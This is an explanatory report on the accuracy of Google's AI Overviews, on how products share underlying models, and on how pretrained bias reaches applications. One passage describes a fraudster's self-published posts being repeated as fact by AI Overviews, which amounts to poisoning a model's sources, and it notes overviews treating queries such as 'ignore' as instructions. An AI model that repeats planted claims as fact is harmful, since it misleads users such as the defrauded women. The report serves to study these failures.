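Xu and colleagues used another company's language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to check whether overviews report their sources correctly. The model split the overviews into 98,020 claims, compared each claim with the full text of every page its overview cited, and gave it one of five labels.

| Result of the check | Share of claims | Example from the audit |
|---|---|---|
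| Clear support | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Support in broader terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m.; a source gave that time for the 2025 ceremony |
| Sources disagree | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024; another source gave 2023 |
| A source contradicts the claim | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon; the source described a loop around it without entering orbit |
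| No source mentions the claim | 7.0% | Coachella tickets are on sale through AXS |

The last three rows make up the 11.0% of claims that Xu and colleagues count as unsupported. The labels look reliable. Human reviewers agreed with 98 of a sample of 100, and the other two were too generous. The labeling model was worse at finding claims, and missed about one fact in six. In the NFL Draft overview, for example, it picked out ABC and the NFL Network as broadcasters but missed ESPN. These omissions shouldn't change the overall rate much, unless the missed facts were much more or less likely to be supported than the rest.

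A claim can be true even if the pages cited for it don't support it. The pages cited for the Coachella claim didn't mention AXS, but AXS may well sell the tickets. The model could have learned such a fact in pretraining or taken it from Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of billions of people, places and things.

The cited pages supported only 48% of claims in the climate category, because overviews took temperatures and rain forecasts from a live feed, and the forecast pages had changed by the time the program downloaded them. The program also didn't download social media posts or videos, so it couldn't find support there. If every doubtful claim in an overview that cited social media was in fact faithful to its source, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. The true share of unfaithful claims is therefore probably between 5% and 11%.

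A supported claim can also be false, because the check only compares the claim with a page. If the page is wrong, a faithful summary of it will be wrong too.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of medical searches, found much worse results. It examined 3,474 overviews and estimated that the cited text supported only 56.7% of the statements that could be checked, with a wide margin of error, from 45% to 69%. The estimate corrects for an automatic checker that was stricter than people. Another fifth of all the statements were factual but had no citation. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, by contrast, health had the best result of any category, with 94.8% of claims supported.

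The methods explain at least part of the gap. Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any page cited in the overview supported it, while the medical study appears to have checked each statement against the citation attached to it. A correct statement supported by one cited page but linked to another would pass the first test and fail the second. The broad audit also contained only 74 health overviews, all from trending queries. The medical study's test is more relevant to a patient who clicks the link beside a sentence about a drug.

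### What the error rate means for a whole answer

When 11% of claims lack support from the cited pages, an answer that makes several claims will often include at least one unsupported claim. If an answer makes five claims and they fail independently, the chance that the pages support all five is 0.89⁵, or about 56%. At the lower rate of 5.3%, it is about 76%.

The claims in one answer are probably not independent, though, because they come from the same retrieved pages and the same reading of the query. If Google's systems fetch pages about the wrong person, every sentence can be wrong. In a weather overview, the temperature, the wind and the chance of rain all fail the check for the same reason.

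The audit's figures suggest that failures cluster in this way. The overviews contained about 13 claims on average. If failures were independent, the pages would fully support only 22% of overviews of that length, but they fully supported 41.9% of all overviews. Some overviews were short and had fewer chances to fail, though that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

The worst overviews are further evidence of this. In 205 overviews, about one in 37, the pages supported fewer than half of the claims. If claims failed independently, this would happen in only about one in 5,500 overviews of average length. So more answers are completely sound than the simple calculation implies, and the faulty ones tend to contain several faults. A reader who finds one mistake in an overview has good reason to distrust the rest of it.

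### Bad pages, misread pages and chatbot habits

Some errors in search answers come from the web pages the model draws on. In a US fraud case from 2026, the FBI alleges that a man posed on social media as a professional football player and, with an accomplice, took about $1.3 million from at least 26 women. When some of the women became suspicious and looked him up, search engines and AI "occasionally stated" that he was a player, according to court documents quoted by Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*. He reportedly then posted a screenshot of an AI Overview that repeated the claim.

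An ordinary list of links could have led the women to the same false posts, but they would have seen that the man had written them himself. The overview left that out and repeated his claim as fact under Google's name. A model that wrote better wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the mistake was trusting the source. A check that compared the overview with his posts would have found that they fully supported it.

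The wording of a query can also bring in bad pages. In *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam (2026) collected a week of Google results in January 2026 on "chemtrails" (the belief that aircraft trails are part of a secret programme to change the weather) and "15-minute cities" (an ordinary planning idea that some people believe is a plot to control residents). They compared neutral searches with searches a believer might type, such as "15 minute city segregation".

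Most overviews rejected the conspiracy theories, though often they did little more than use the word "misinformation". Of the overviews on 15-minute cities, 12.5% presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. One described critics' worries about control as "blurring the lines between convenience and surveillance". The overviews on chemtrails were better, and seldom mentioned the conspiracy theory. Google had demoted misleading pages on chemtrails after researchers criticised its results in 2015, and that change may now be keeping false claims out of the overviews as well. The evidence covers only two topics and one week, and the ordinary links also included videos and posts promoting the theories.

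Google replied that overviews, like traditional search, are meant to match web content to the words of a query, and that "the vast majority provide accurate information". The first point fairly describes how a loaded question gets a loaded answer, but it is a weaker defence for a written answer than for a list of links, because the model writes the text and could have described the claims as false. A Munich court has held Google liable for false statements in an overview.

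Other errors occur when the pages are right and the model misreports them. In the Artemis II example, the source said the spacecraft would not enter lunar orbit, but the overview said it would. Xu and colleagues found that how accurately overviews reported their sources was largely independent of the sources' quality. If that is right, Google can't fix misreporting by finding better pages. The finding also weakens Google's statement that overviews "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might". Grounding reduces invention, but 2.7% of the claims contradicted a page the overview cited.

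A third group of errors has little to do with web pages. In May 2026 AI Overviews mishandled queries such as "ignore" and "remember", apparently because the model treated the word as an instruction when the user wanted a definition. In June a user searched for "you mean a lot to me", expecting an explanation of the phrase, and the overview replied "the feeling is mutual". Mehta (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal*, tried this and similar phrases and got a mixture of endearments and normal explanations. The usual search results still appeared further down the page.

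These faults are harmless, but a search engine that only ranks pages couldn't have produced them. Although BERT can misjudge what a query means, it can't write a reply. A generator post-trained for conversation has learned to treat text as a message to answer, and a short query often looks exactly like one.

The same phrases drew polite thanks rather than affection when Mehta tried them in the Gemini app, ChatGPT and Claude. The conversational habit may come from the shared base model, if post-training suppressed it in the app but not in search. It may equally have come from the search team's own training. One journalist's test of a few phrases isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but it shows that products from one model family can behave differently on the same input.

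Google acknowledged the May fault, but Mehta reported in mid-June that the company had not yet fixed it, although it had quickly corrected an earlier error in which overviews still gave the year as 2024. An engineer might have fixed a similar fault in a hand-made ranking signal by moving one midpoint. It is harder to change how a model responds to a whole class of short phrases without making its other answers worse.

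### Whether users are more satisfied

Google's main evidence that overviews help people is that people like them. The US District Court for the District of Columbia accepted that overviews had been good for Search overall. Reid agreed in her testimony that people who use overviews search more and are more satisfied with their results, and said that US queries had risen by 1.5% to 2% since the launch. According to Kanchwala, Google reported in October 2026 that queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years, and attributed this to its AI features.

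However, people who use overviews may differ from people who don't, and someone may search again because the first answer was poor. A field experiment by Agarwal and Sen avoids the first problem by randomly assigning people to see overviews or not. According to Xu and colleagues' summary, overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% and raised the share of searches that ended without a click by 33%, but users reported no gain in satisfaction. The experiment is better evidence of overviews' effects than Google's comparison of users. But Google's figures cover far more people, and the product has changed since Google collected the earlier ones, so overviews may still help with some kinds of question.

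User satisfaction is a poor test of accuracy. A user who reads the false claim that Artemis II orbits the Moon and clicks nothing has no reason to be dissatisfied. The overview links to a page that would correct the mistake, but fewer people now open it.

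## When two products count as using the same model

AI Overviews and the Gemini app responded differently to the same affectionate phrases in Mehta's test, although Gemini models write the text in both. The two products evidently don't run the same model in every sense. What they share matters for safety, because a factual error in a base model can affect every product built on it, while bad behavior introduced by one team's fine-tuning may affect only that team's product.

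Two products share a model most closely when they run identical parameters (also called weights) behind one service. The connection is a little looser when products fine-tune the same base model differently, or when a company trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, which is called distillation. It is looser still when different teams train models separately on the same data, and loosest when the products have only a supplier in common.

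Suppose a model has two faults. In pretraining it learned the false claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and in post-training it learned to answer any short phrase as if it were a personal message. How widely each fault appears across products depends on how much of the model they share.

| What the products share | The wrong capital | The chatty habit |
|---|---|---|
| Identical parameters | Carries over | Carries over, unless a product's instructions suppress it |
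| One base model, fine-tuned differently | Usually carries over | Need not carry over |
| A larger model's outputs (distillation) | Carries over if the outputs contain it | Very likely carries over |
| Training data | Likely, if the data often contain the mistake | Need not carry over |
| Only a supplier | Only through shared data or methods | Only through shared data or methods |

### Identical parameters

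OpenAI sells access to its models through an API, which lets one company's software send a request to another's and receive the answer. Two customers who choose the same version send their text to the same parameters, so any error in those parameters can affect both products, and an outage of the service would stop both. For example, users of DuckDuckGo's chat service, Duck.ai, talk to other companies' systems, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Meta AI, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

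Two products with identical parameters can still give different answers, because each company adds its own instructions and many add retrieved web pages. If the shared model gets Australia's capital wrong, a product that retrieves a page about Canberra will probably still answer correctly, while a product that retrieves nothing will repeat the mistake. The fault is in both products but shows in only one, so testing one can miss errors that the other's users regularly see.

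Products can also share an important part that isn't a model. Meta builds its own language models, but the court found that Google supplies Meta with a search interface for grounding their answers. Microsoft grounds some answers from its assistant Copilot on Bing's results. If Google ranks a bad page highly, Meta's assistant could repeat that page's contents even though no Google model wrote the answer.

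### One base model, different fine-tuning

A Google witness named Collins testified in 2025 that Google had no significant product without generative AI. Those products can still use different models. AI Overviews and the Gemini app, for example, run on different branches of the Gemini family. Some Android phones also carry Gemini Nano, which is small enough to run on the phone itself. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the Gemini app runs on models in Google's data centres and doesn't use Nano. A fault from Nano's own training could therefore affect a phone feature that uses Nano without affecting the Gemini app on the same phone, even though Nano and the app share the Gemini name.

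Models fine-tuned from the same base model should share factual errors more reliably than tone. If none of the fine-tuning examples mention Australia, fine-tuning is unlikely to change what the model learned about the country's capital. But the examples nearly always affect how the model addresses the user, whatever the subject.

BERT is the most copied case, with thousands of outside developers fine-tuning their own copies. Reports from 2022 put its downloads at about 24 million a month. This figure indicates how many systems may have begun from the same parameters, but it isn't a count of products, since an automated system may download the same file every time it starts, while a company may download it once and use it in a hundred places. Each copy is then modified separately, so an improvement Google makes to BERT in Search doesn't reach any of them.

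Perplexity, which answers questions by searching the web and summarising the results, works in a similar way with larger models. As of 2025 it post-trained models that Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek had pretrained, including one that DeepSeek released openly, and trained no base model of its own. Because Perplexity has its own copy of the DeepSeek model, DeepSeek can't withdraw or alter it, but Perplexity has to correct any inherited mistakes itself. Perplexity used several language models to write its answers, so a fault in the DeepSeek model would have affected only some of the answers.

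Microsoft uses a mixture of OpenAI models and others in Bing, so Bing fits two degrees of sharing at once. Where Microsoft left an OpenAI model unchanged, Bing could be running the same parameters as another OpenAI customer. Where it fine-tuned the model, only the base was the same. Where it used another company's model, Bing had no more in common with ChatGPT than any other chatbot has. Whether Bing "runs on OpenAI" therefore depends on the feature, and probably on the date.

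### Distillation

In distillation, engineers train a student model, usually a smaller one, to reproduce the outputs of a large teacher model. They don't need to copy any of the teacher's parameters, so the student gets from the teacher only what those outputs convey.

Suppose the teacher, asked for Australia's capital, gives Sydney a probability of 0.7 and Canberra 0.3. Engineers who have access to these probabilities can train the student to match them. If q is the probability that the student gives Sydney, the training penalty is

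−(0.7 × log q + 0.3 × log(1 − q)).

This is smallest when q is 0.7, so the student matches both the teacher's error and its uncertainty. If engineers collect only the teacher's most likely answer, they get "Sydney" every time, and the same training pushes q towards 1, which makes the student more confident of the mistake than the teacher was.

Distillation can also fail to pass on the mistake. The engineers might check the teacher's answers against an encyclopedia and delete the wrong ones, or they might never ask it about Australia, in which case the student's answer depends on the rest of its training. A chatty tone is harder to remove, because it runs through almost every output and fact-checking doesn't catch it. A distilled model may pick up its teacher's tone more reliably than its rarer factual mistakes, which is roughly the reverse of what happens between two branches of one base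 model.

The student model also has faults of its own. It usually has fewer parameters in which to store facts, and it may imitate a confident answer from the teacher without having learned the knowledge behind it.

### The same data, or only the same supplier

Two companies can train models on the same web pages without the models sharing any parameters. If thousands of those pages say Sydney is the capital of Australia, both models may learn that mistake. Errors that come from chance, such as the random numbers used to start training, may differ between the models. Researchers have found that separately built models often make the same mistakes, though shared training data is only one possible reason.

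It is difficult to say how much training data the big models share. They all rely mainly on public web pages, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, but companies discard most of what they collect. An expert witness described one collection in which filtering kept only 0.14% of the original data. Two companies could therefore start with the same pages, filter them differently, and train on very different text. Google also pretrains Gemini on text from its own crawl of the web. Common Crawl, a collection open to everyone, is much smaller, with a little over 3 billion documents, according to a Google document quoted by the court.

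Google makes both BERT and Gemini, but Gemini doesn't inherit BERT's misreading of a query. The two could still fail together if Google used the same mistaken rule about which text to trust when training both.

Business deals often show only that companies share a supplier. In 2025 the court listed Apple, T-Mobile, Yahoo, DuckDuckGo and Microsoft as partners of OpenAI. The list is good evidence that these five companies had a supplier in common, but not of which models they used or whether they changed them. One device can also depend on more than one supplier. Samsung phones, for example, carried both Gemini Nano and Samsung's own model, Gauss.

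### Siri and Gemini

Apple's assistant Siri is the hardest case, because Apple and Google have described their collaboration in several ways that don't quite match. Apple added ChatGPT to its devices in December 2024. In a joint statement with Apple, Google (2026) announced in January that the next Apple Foundation Models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, a digest of press reports about the deal, put the price at $1 billion a year. Apple would reportedly fine-tune Google's models, including a Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters that Google had modified for Apple's servers. If those reports are right, Siri and the Gemini app would use different versions of Gemini.

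Apple presented the new Siri in June. Its software chief, Craig Federighi, told reporters that Apple did not use any of the Gemini models that Google deploys to its customers, any of the Gemini app's code, or Google Search as a source of knowledge, according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). Yet *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) reported the same week that Siri ran on "a custom Gemini model". Part of the confusion comes from the name. Google uses "Gemini" for both a series of models and an assistant that competes with Siri, as Lovejoy (2026) pointed out in *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini*.

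If Federighi's statement is literally true, Apple's model doesn't have the same parameters as the models Google deploys to its own customers, but it could still be a version of Gemini that Google made only for Apple.

In its technical account, also from June, Apple describes a family of five models "custom-built in collaboration with Google" but doesn't mention Gemini. Two run on the device. Core has 3 billion parameters, and Core Advanced has 20 billion, of which it uses 1 to 4 billion at a time. The other three run on servers: Cloud for everyday requests, a model for images, and Cloud Pro for the most demanding work. Apple reports that it pretrained on TPUs, Google's own chips, and that the training data included synthetic data, which models generate.

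The most important claim in the account is that all five models "shared a common initial foundation" before they specialised. They can't all be fine-tuned versions of one base model, because they differ too much in size and design, and one of them makes images. Apple may have cut down and rebuilt a common model, or "foundation" may refer to data and an early stage of training. Apple also doesn't explain who built the foundation. If it was a Gemini base model, Siri is closer to Gemini than Federighi made it sound.

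Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president for AI, was more specific than Federighi at the same talk. He said that four of the models were trained on proprietary data and "refined using outputs from Gemini frontier models". This is distillation, as MacRumors also described it. The design of Core Advanced also fits a distilled model better than a copy of Gemini. It depends on a method for switching on only part of the network, and MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple's Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* (2026) noted that Apple's researchers first submitted their paper on this method in January 2025, a year before the deal with Google became public. MacStories also guessed that Apple had used distillation.

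In *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, Simon (2026) independently tested Core Advanced on a Mac, measuring how it read its files, used memory and counted text. He didn't open the model's files because Apple's licence forbids reverse engineering. The only Google part he could identify was the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. Its vocabulary of 262,144 entries is that of Gemma 3, one of Google's openly released models. This confirms a technical link but doesn't settle what kind it is. A shared vocabulary makes distillation easier, since the student can match the teacher's probabilities token by token. But Apple would also have needed this tokenizer if it had started from Google's parameters, and it could have adopted the tokenizer for convenience.

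Apple's technical account and Subramanya's remark together describe distillation for four of the models. It is unclear whether the fifth, Cloud Pro, was also distilled. Subramanya didn't include it among the four, and compared its quality to that of Gemini's frontier models. It also runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud, whereas Apple built the others for its own chips. Cloud Pro is the most likely of the five to be a fine-tuned version of Gemini, though renting Google's computers doesn't prove that Apple runs Google's model on them. By August, Apple was saying that Google supplied part of the technical foundation and that Apple developed and optimised the final models, as reported by Kitson (2026) in *Gemini technology won't be directly built into Siri AI*. That is compatible with Cloud Pro being either distilled from Gemini or a fine-tuned version of it.

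If Apple distilled its models from Gemini, Siri may repeat mistakes in the Gemini outputs Apple trained on, and it may pick up some of Gemini's style. It would not necessarily have faults that Google's search team introduced when adapting Gemini for AI Overviews. Siri gets its information on current events from Apple's own World Knowledge Service, so it also would not repeat an overview's error merely because Google had retrieved a bad page. If Google corrects a mistake in Gemini that Apple's models have already learned, they will keep making it until Apple retrains them.

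"Siri" also refers to several models. Software on the device sends each request to one of them, depending on how complex the request is and how much personal information it needs. The model on the device also varies with the hardware, as Apple confirmed to a developer on its support forum. Two people who ask Siri the same question may therefore get answers from models with different relationships to Gemini.

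Apple's own features probably have more in common with one another than Siri has with the Gemini app. Simon found that the model available to other companies' apps is a base model plus an adapter, a small set of extra parameters for a particular use. He assumes that Apple tunes each of its own features with such an adapter. If so, a fault in the base model could appear in many of them at once. But some of the protection is separate, because requests also pass through two small safety models with a different tokenizer, which Apple can update without changing the main model.

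### What outsiders can find out

In the antitrust case against Google, the lawyers asked which company supplied whom, and only occasionally what a supplier's model had been turned into. The answers also describe the spring of 2025, and several generations of models have come out since then.

Ecosystem Graphs, a public map that Stanford researchers began in 2023, links datasets to the models trained on them and models to the products that use them. Someone who learns of a fault in a model can use the map to look up which products might have it. But the researchers can only add links that somebody has disclosed, so a missing link is weak evidence that two products are independent. A link also doesn't show how much a model and a product share unless someone labels it. For example, Gemini would be linked to both AI Overviews and Siri, although a false fact in the base model would be more likely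 to reach AI Overviews than Siri.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of the index, rated 13 companies on what they disclose, using 100 yes-or-no indicators. One indicator is whether a company discloses the models from which its own model derives, including any teacher used for distillation. Others cover the main sources of synthetic data, the five leading products inside the company that use the model, and the five leading products outside it. If every company disclosed all of this, readers could place a large share of the market on the scale from identical parameters to a common supplier.

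Companies are still far from giving full answers. Their average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of the fall reflects a harder test, because the researchers replaced many indicators and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, raised the bar for several others. But Wan and colleagues also found companies withholding information they previously published. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36, which is unfortunate because many other companies' products depend on those two.

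The index also suits companies that supply models better than those that adapt them. It covers each company's flagship model, so it could miss a branch such as the one behind AI Overviews even if Google answered every question. It scored 13 companies, but not Microsoft, Perplexity or Apple. In June Apple promised to publish a technical report on its new models later in the summer. In late October Simon wrote that Apple had still not published a model card, the standard summary of what a model is, for Core Advanced. He compiled one himself from Apple's statements and his own measurements.

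## Whether a pretrained model's biases reach the products built on it

A false fact in a base model, such as the wrong capital for Australia, is fairly easy to trace into a product because one question can check for it. A bias is harder to trace because it is a tendency across many cases. A model that associates nursing with women may get any one sentence about a nurse right, so the association shows only when someone counts the model's errors over hundreds of sentences.

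Studies have found that how much of a pretrained model's bias reaches a product depends on how developers adapt the model. When developers fine-tune a model on examples of one task, the examples usually matter more than the base model's bias. When they only write instructions for the model, most of its pattern of bias remains. In search, a much-studied preference for machine-written text seems to come largely from a dataset that many search models share, and some of the pretrained models did not have this preference.

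### The bias transfer hypothesis

The bias transfer hypothesis holds that intrinsic bias, which researchers measure in a base model before adaptation, causes application bias in the products developers build on it. Application bias, which many papers call extrinsic bias, is bias in what the finished product does to people or content. Steed, Panda and colleagues named the hypothesis in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022) and tested it on RoBERTa, a version of BERT that Facebook trained for longer on more text.

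In one test, a fine-tuned classifier reads an online biography and predicts which of 28 occupations the person has. An employer might use such a classifier to find job candidates.

To measure intrinsic bias, they gave the base model sentences such as "___ is a nurse" and compared the probabilities of "she" and "he". A model may favour "he" in every sentence, so they divided each probability by the one the model gives with the occupation blanked out too. Suppose the model gives "she" 0.6 and "he" 0.2 in the nurse sentence, but 0.3 and 0.4 without the occupation. The bias score is

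log(0.6 / 0.3) − log(0.2 / 0.4) = log 2 − log 0.5 ≈ 1.39.

A score of zero would mean that the word "nurse" doesn't move the model towards either pronoun.

To measure application bias, they compared how often the classifier recognised the real occupations of people whose biographies used "she" and "he". If it recognised 50 of 100 surgeons in the first group and 65 of 100 in the second, the ratio would be 50/65, or about 0.77. They found a gap of about this size, with surgeons whose biographies used "he" 1.3 times as likely to be recognised. They had deleted the pronouns from the biographies beforehand, so the classifier must have relied on other words that hint at gender, such as "mother".

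### Why a correlation is weak evidence

Across the 28 occupations, the two measures correlated at 0.43, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. In a second test, on a classifier that flags toxic comments, the correlation was 0.59.

These numbers could reflect either transfer or a common cause of the two biases. Web pages mention female nurses more often than male ones. RoBERTa learned from such text in pretraining, and the biographies for fine-tuning also came from the web. A classifier's bias could therefore correlate with the base model's even if the classifier learned all of it from the biographies.

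A stronger test is to change the base model, keep the fine-tuning data the same, and measure the product's bias again. If the base model's biases reach the product, a less biased base model should give a less biased product.

### What survives fine-tuning

The first results did not support the hypothesis. Steed and colleagues recount that in 2021 Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no reliable correlation between intrinsic and application bias in systems built on word2vec-style embeddings. However, those embeddings are much simpler than BERT, and a lack of correlation can also mean that one of the measures is poor.

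Steed and colleagues ran a stronger test. They tried adding random noise to RoBERTa's embeddings, applying an algorithm that removes bias-related directions from them, and skipping pretraining altogether by starting from random parameters. The occupation classifier's bias hardly changed. Without pretraining, its biases across the 28 occupations still correlated at 0.93 with those of the ordinary classifier. With the debiasing algorithm at 50 times its normal strength, the correlation was 0.96.

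The results for the toxicity classifier were less clear. Steed and colleagues trained it on nearly 130,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and counted how often it wrongly flagged harmless comments containing any of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" or "Muslim". Skipping pretraining reduced the median bias slightly, but the largest biases, including the one against "gay", did not shrink. The correlation with the ordinary classifier fell to 0.64. The comparison is somewhat unfair because skipping pretraining also cut the classifier's accuracy from 94.3% to 67.4%.

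Steed and colleagues then used regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others fixed, to compare bias in the base model with bias in the fine-tuning data. A 10% rise in the share of "she" biographies within an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of recognition rates. Lowering the intrinsic score by 0.3, about the reduction the debiasing algorithm produced for nurses, was associated with a change of only 0.5%. The base model mattered more for toxic comments than for biographies. A large increase in its negative associations with a term corresponded to 3.7% more false flags, while a 10% rise in the share of the term's mentions that were toxic corresponded to 6.3% more.

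Developers can't ignore the base model and rely on cleaning their fine-tuning data, because the obvious ways of cleaning it failed to remove the biases. Balancing the number of "she" and "he" biographies in each occupation left the biases almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.94. Deleting every comment that mentioned an identity term also did little to reduce them. The classifier labelled the single word "gay" toxic, and Steed and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa had learned this from insults on the web. When they deleted the same comments and also skipped pretraining, the old pattern of bias disappeared. Some bias therefore came from pretraining, and it mattered most where the fine-tuning examples offered nothing to replace it.

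Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had more success with changes upstream. They fine-tuned a model on one task with an added objective that reduced bias, then replaced its output layer and fine-tuned it on another task without further bias mitigation. Their tasks included hate-speech detection and predicting occupations from short biographies. The first round of fine-tuning can reduce bias in the later task, perhaps because it retrains the network, whereas the algorithm that Steed and colleagues used only edits embeddings.

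Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on larger models in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*. They asked three open models questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. Meta's Llama 3.1 gave the stereotypical answer an average probability of 0.78 and the other 0.22, a gap of 0.56. They retrained the models with several objectives, including a penalty equal to the squared difference between the two probabilities, and Llama's gap fell to 0.06. The penalty matters because a simpler method, which discouraged the stereotypical answer and encouraged the other one without penalising the gap, pushed Google's small Gemma model to the opposite stereotype.

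Arzaghi and colleagues then fine-tuned the original and retrained models to predict from personal records whether someone has a job, earns more than $50,000 or is a good credit risk. Fairness between men and women improved in 23 of 27 comparisons. The improvement was statistically significant on two of the three fairness measures, but not on the third, which compares accuracy for men and women (p = 0.089).

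The experiment is direct evidence that intrinsic bias can cause application bias, though the effect was mostly small. Llama's intrinsic gap shrank by almost 90%, but in the income task, the difference between the shares of men and women it predicted would earn over $50,000 fell only from 30.8 to 30.3 percentage points. Most of that difference was probably in the income records. On a small dataset of German loans, the equivalent difference for Llama rose from 5.0 to 11.8 points.

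### What survives prompting

Many developers now adapt a model without training it, so its parameters stay the same. They write a prompt, which is text containing instructions for the model and sometimes a few worked examples.

In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple (2025) studied what happens to a model's bias when it is prompted. They tested how well two Llama 3 models, Falcon and Mistral, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, work out whom a pronoun refers to. Each of the 3,160 test sentences mentions two occupations. In "The carpenter met the nurse and thanked him", "him" must grammatically be the nurse. In "The carpenter phoned the nurse because she was late", "she" could be either, so the correct multiple-choice answer is "unknown".

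Earlier studies had measured intrinsic and application bias in different ways, which could itself have caused a low correlation between them. Sivakumar and colleagues used one measure for both. For each occupation, they took how often the model chose it in sentences with a male pronoun and subtracted how often the model chose it in sentences with a female pronoun. If a model picks "carpenter" in 80% of the "he" sentences and 30% of the "she" sentences, its bias for carpenters is 50 percentage points. They measured this once when the model continued the text and again when it answered a prompted question.

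The correlation between the two was at least 0.94 for every model. In a similar test of question answering, it was at least 0.98 for age, but only 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality.

A correlation of 0.94 means that bias varied across occupations in nearly the same way before and after prompting, not that 94% of it survived. If prompting halved the bias for every occupation, the correlation would be 1. Something close to this happened with the largest Llama model, which still leaned towards men for the same jobs even though its average bias fell from 22.0 to 9.9 points.

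Prompting lowered the smaller Llama model's bias from 27.7 to 7.3 points on sentences where grammar determines the answer, but where the answer is unknown, the bias rose slightly, from 46.0 to 48.7. A product that has to fill in details the user left out would therefore still tend to rely on stereotypes.

Sivakumar and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by changing the prompt. These are some of their results for the smaller Llama model:

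| Change to the prompt | Average bias (points) | Correlation with intrinsic bias |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8 | 0.98 |
| Ask for an answer that promotes gender equality | 25.8 | 0.96 |
| Have the model explain stereotypes, then answer | 29.0 | 0.97 |
| Ask first with neutral placeholders, then with the original words | 5.7 | 0.69 |
| State that all people in each job are of the less expected gender | 18.1 | −0.62 |
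| State that most of them are | 9.3 | −0.47 |

The placeholder method's success did not extend to Mistral and Falcon, where the correlation stayed at 0.95 and 0.93. Stating the opposite stereotype gives a negative correlation, which is little improvement because the model then tends to be biased the other way, for example against male nurses instead of female carpenters. On Falcon, the correlation remained 0.87 even with this method. No prompt worked consistently across models, tasks and groups of people.

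Asking the model for biased answers also had surprisingly little effect. In *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models*, an earlier version of the study, Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024) told the smaller Llama model to choose the answer that "embraces misogyny and gender bias". Its average bias rose by only five points, and the correlation was still 0.97.

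Sivakumar and colleagues make no causal claim, and the correlation they report, like the one in RoBERTa, may have another explanation. Their study has no fine-tuning data that could act as a common cause, but both measurements use the same sentences and the same parameters, so a high correlation is partly what one would expect from measuring nearly the same thing twice. The failed remedies are more informative, because each was an attempt to change the outcome without changing the model.

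### Why prompting could preserve more bias than fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow task changes a model's parameters using thousands of examples, each with information about which answers are right. If the examples contain a bias, the model learns it, and this can overwrite what it had learned before. A prompt, however many examples it contains, affects which associations the model uses but doesn't erase any.

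The kind of fine-tuning also matters. Sivakumar and colleagues compared Mistral and Falcon before and after instruction tuning, the broad post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. The pattern of bias barely changed, with a correlation between the biases before and after tuning of 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon. Instruction examples cover many subjects, and probably few of them concern gender and occupation, whereas every entry in a dataset of 400,000 biographies labelled by occupation bears on that subject.

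Other differences between the studies could explain some of the contrast. RoBERTa is a small encoder, while the prompted models are generators with at least 7 billion parameters. The studies also used different tasks and measures. Neither study fine-tuned and prompted the same model for the same task, which would be the cleanest comparison.

Still, the practical difference is large. A company that rents a model through an API often has no access to its parameters, and prompting may be the only adaptation it can afford. Such a company shouldn't rely on the older finding that a base model's bias matters little, because that finding came from products built differently. The AI Overviews model is somewhere in between, since Google post-trains it for search and then gives it retrieved pages. None of these experiments tested Gemini, so they can't show which of its biases reach Google's answers.

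### Gender bias in search rankings

A ranking model can show gender bias by favouring pages about men, even though it generates no text. In *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?* (2020), Navid Rekabsaz and Markus Schedl ran queries that have nothing to do with gender and measured how far male or female words dominated the top results. Every system favoured male text, including the word-matching formula BM25. Neural rankers did so more strongly, and those based on BERT-like models did so most of all. The bias also generally rose when a neural ranker started from pretrained embeddings.

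That last result fits the bias transfer hypothesis, but the measure counts words rather than mistakes, and a ranker can return more text about men because the most relevant passages happen to be about men. A 2021 follow-up by Rekabsaz, Simone Kopeinik and Schedl addressed this by separating the ranker's contribution from the collection's. They also found that BERT rankers became significantly fairer, with no significant loss of quality, when an extra training objective removed information about gender during fine-tuning. As with the biographies, developers could reduce the bias considerably during fine-tuning, whatever its origin.

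### The preference for machine-written text

Source bias is the tendency of neural retrievers to rank machine-written text above human text with the same meaning. Dai, Zhou and colleagues first reported it in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (2023). They used collections in which Llama 2 had rewritten each human passage, indexed both versions together and had retrievers rank them. The neural retrievers, mostly dual encoders built on BERT or similar models, tended to rank the rewrites higher.

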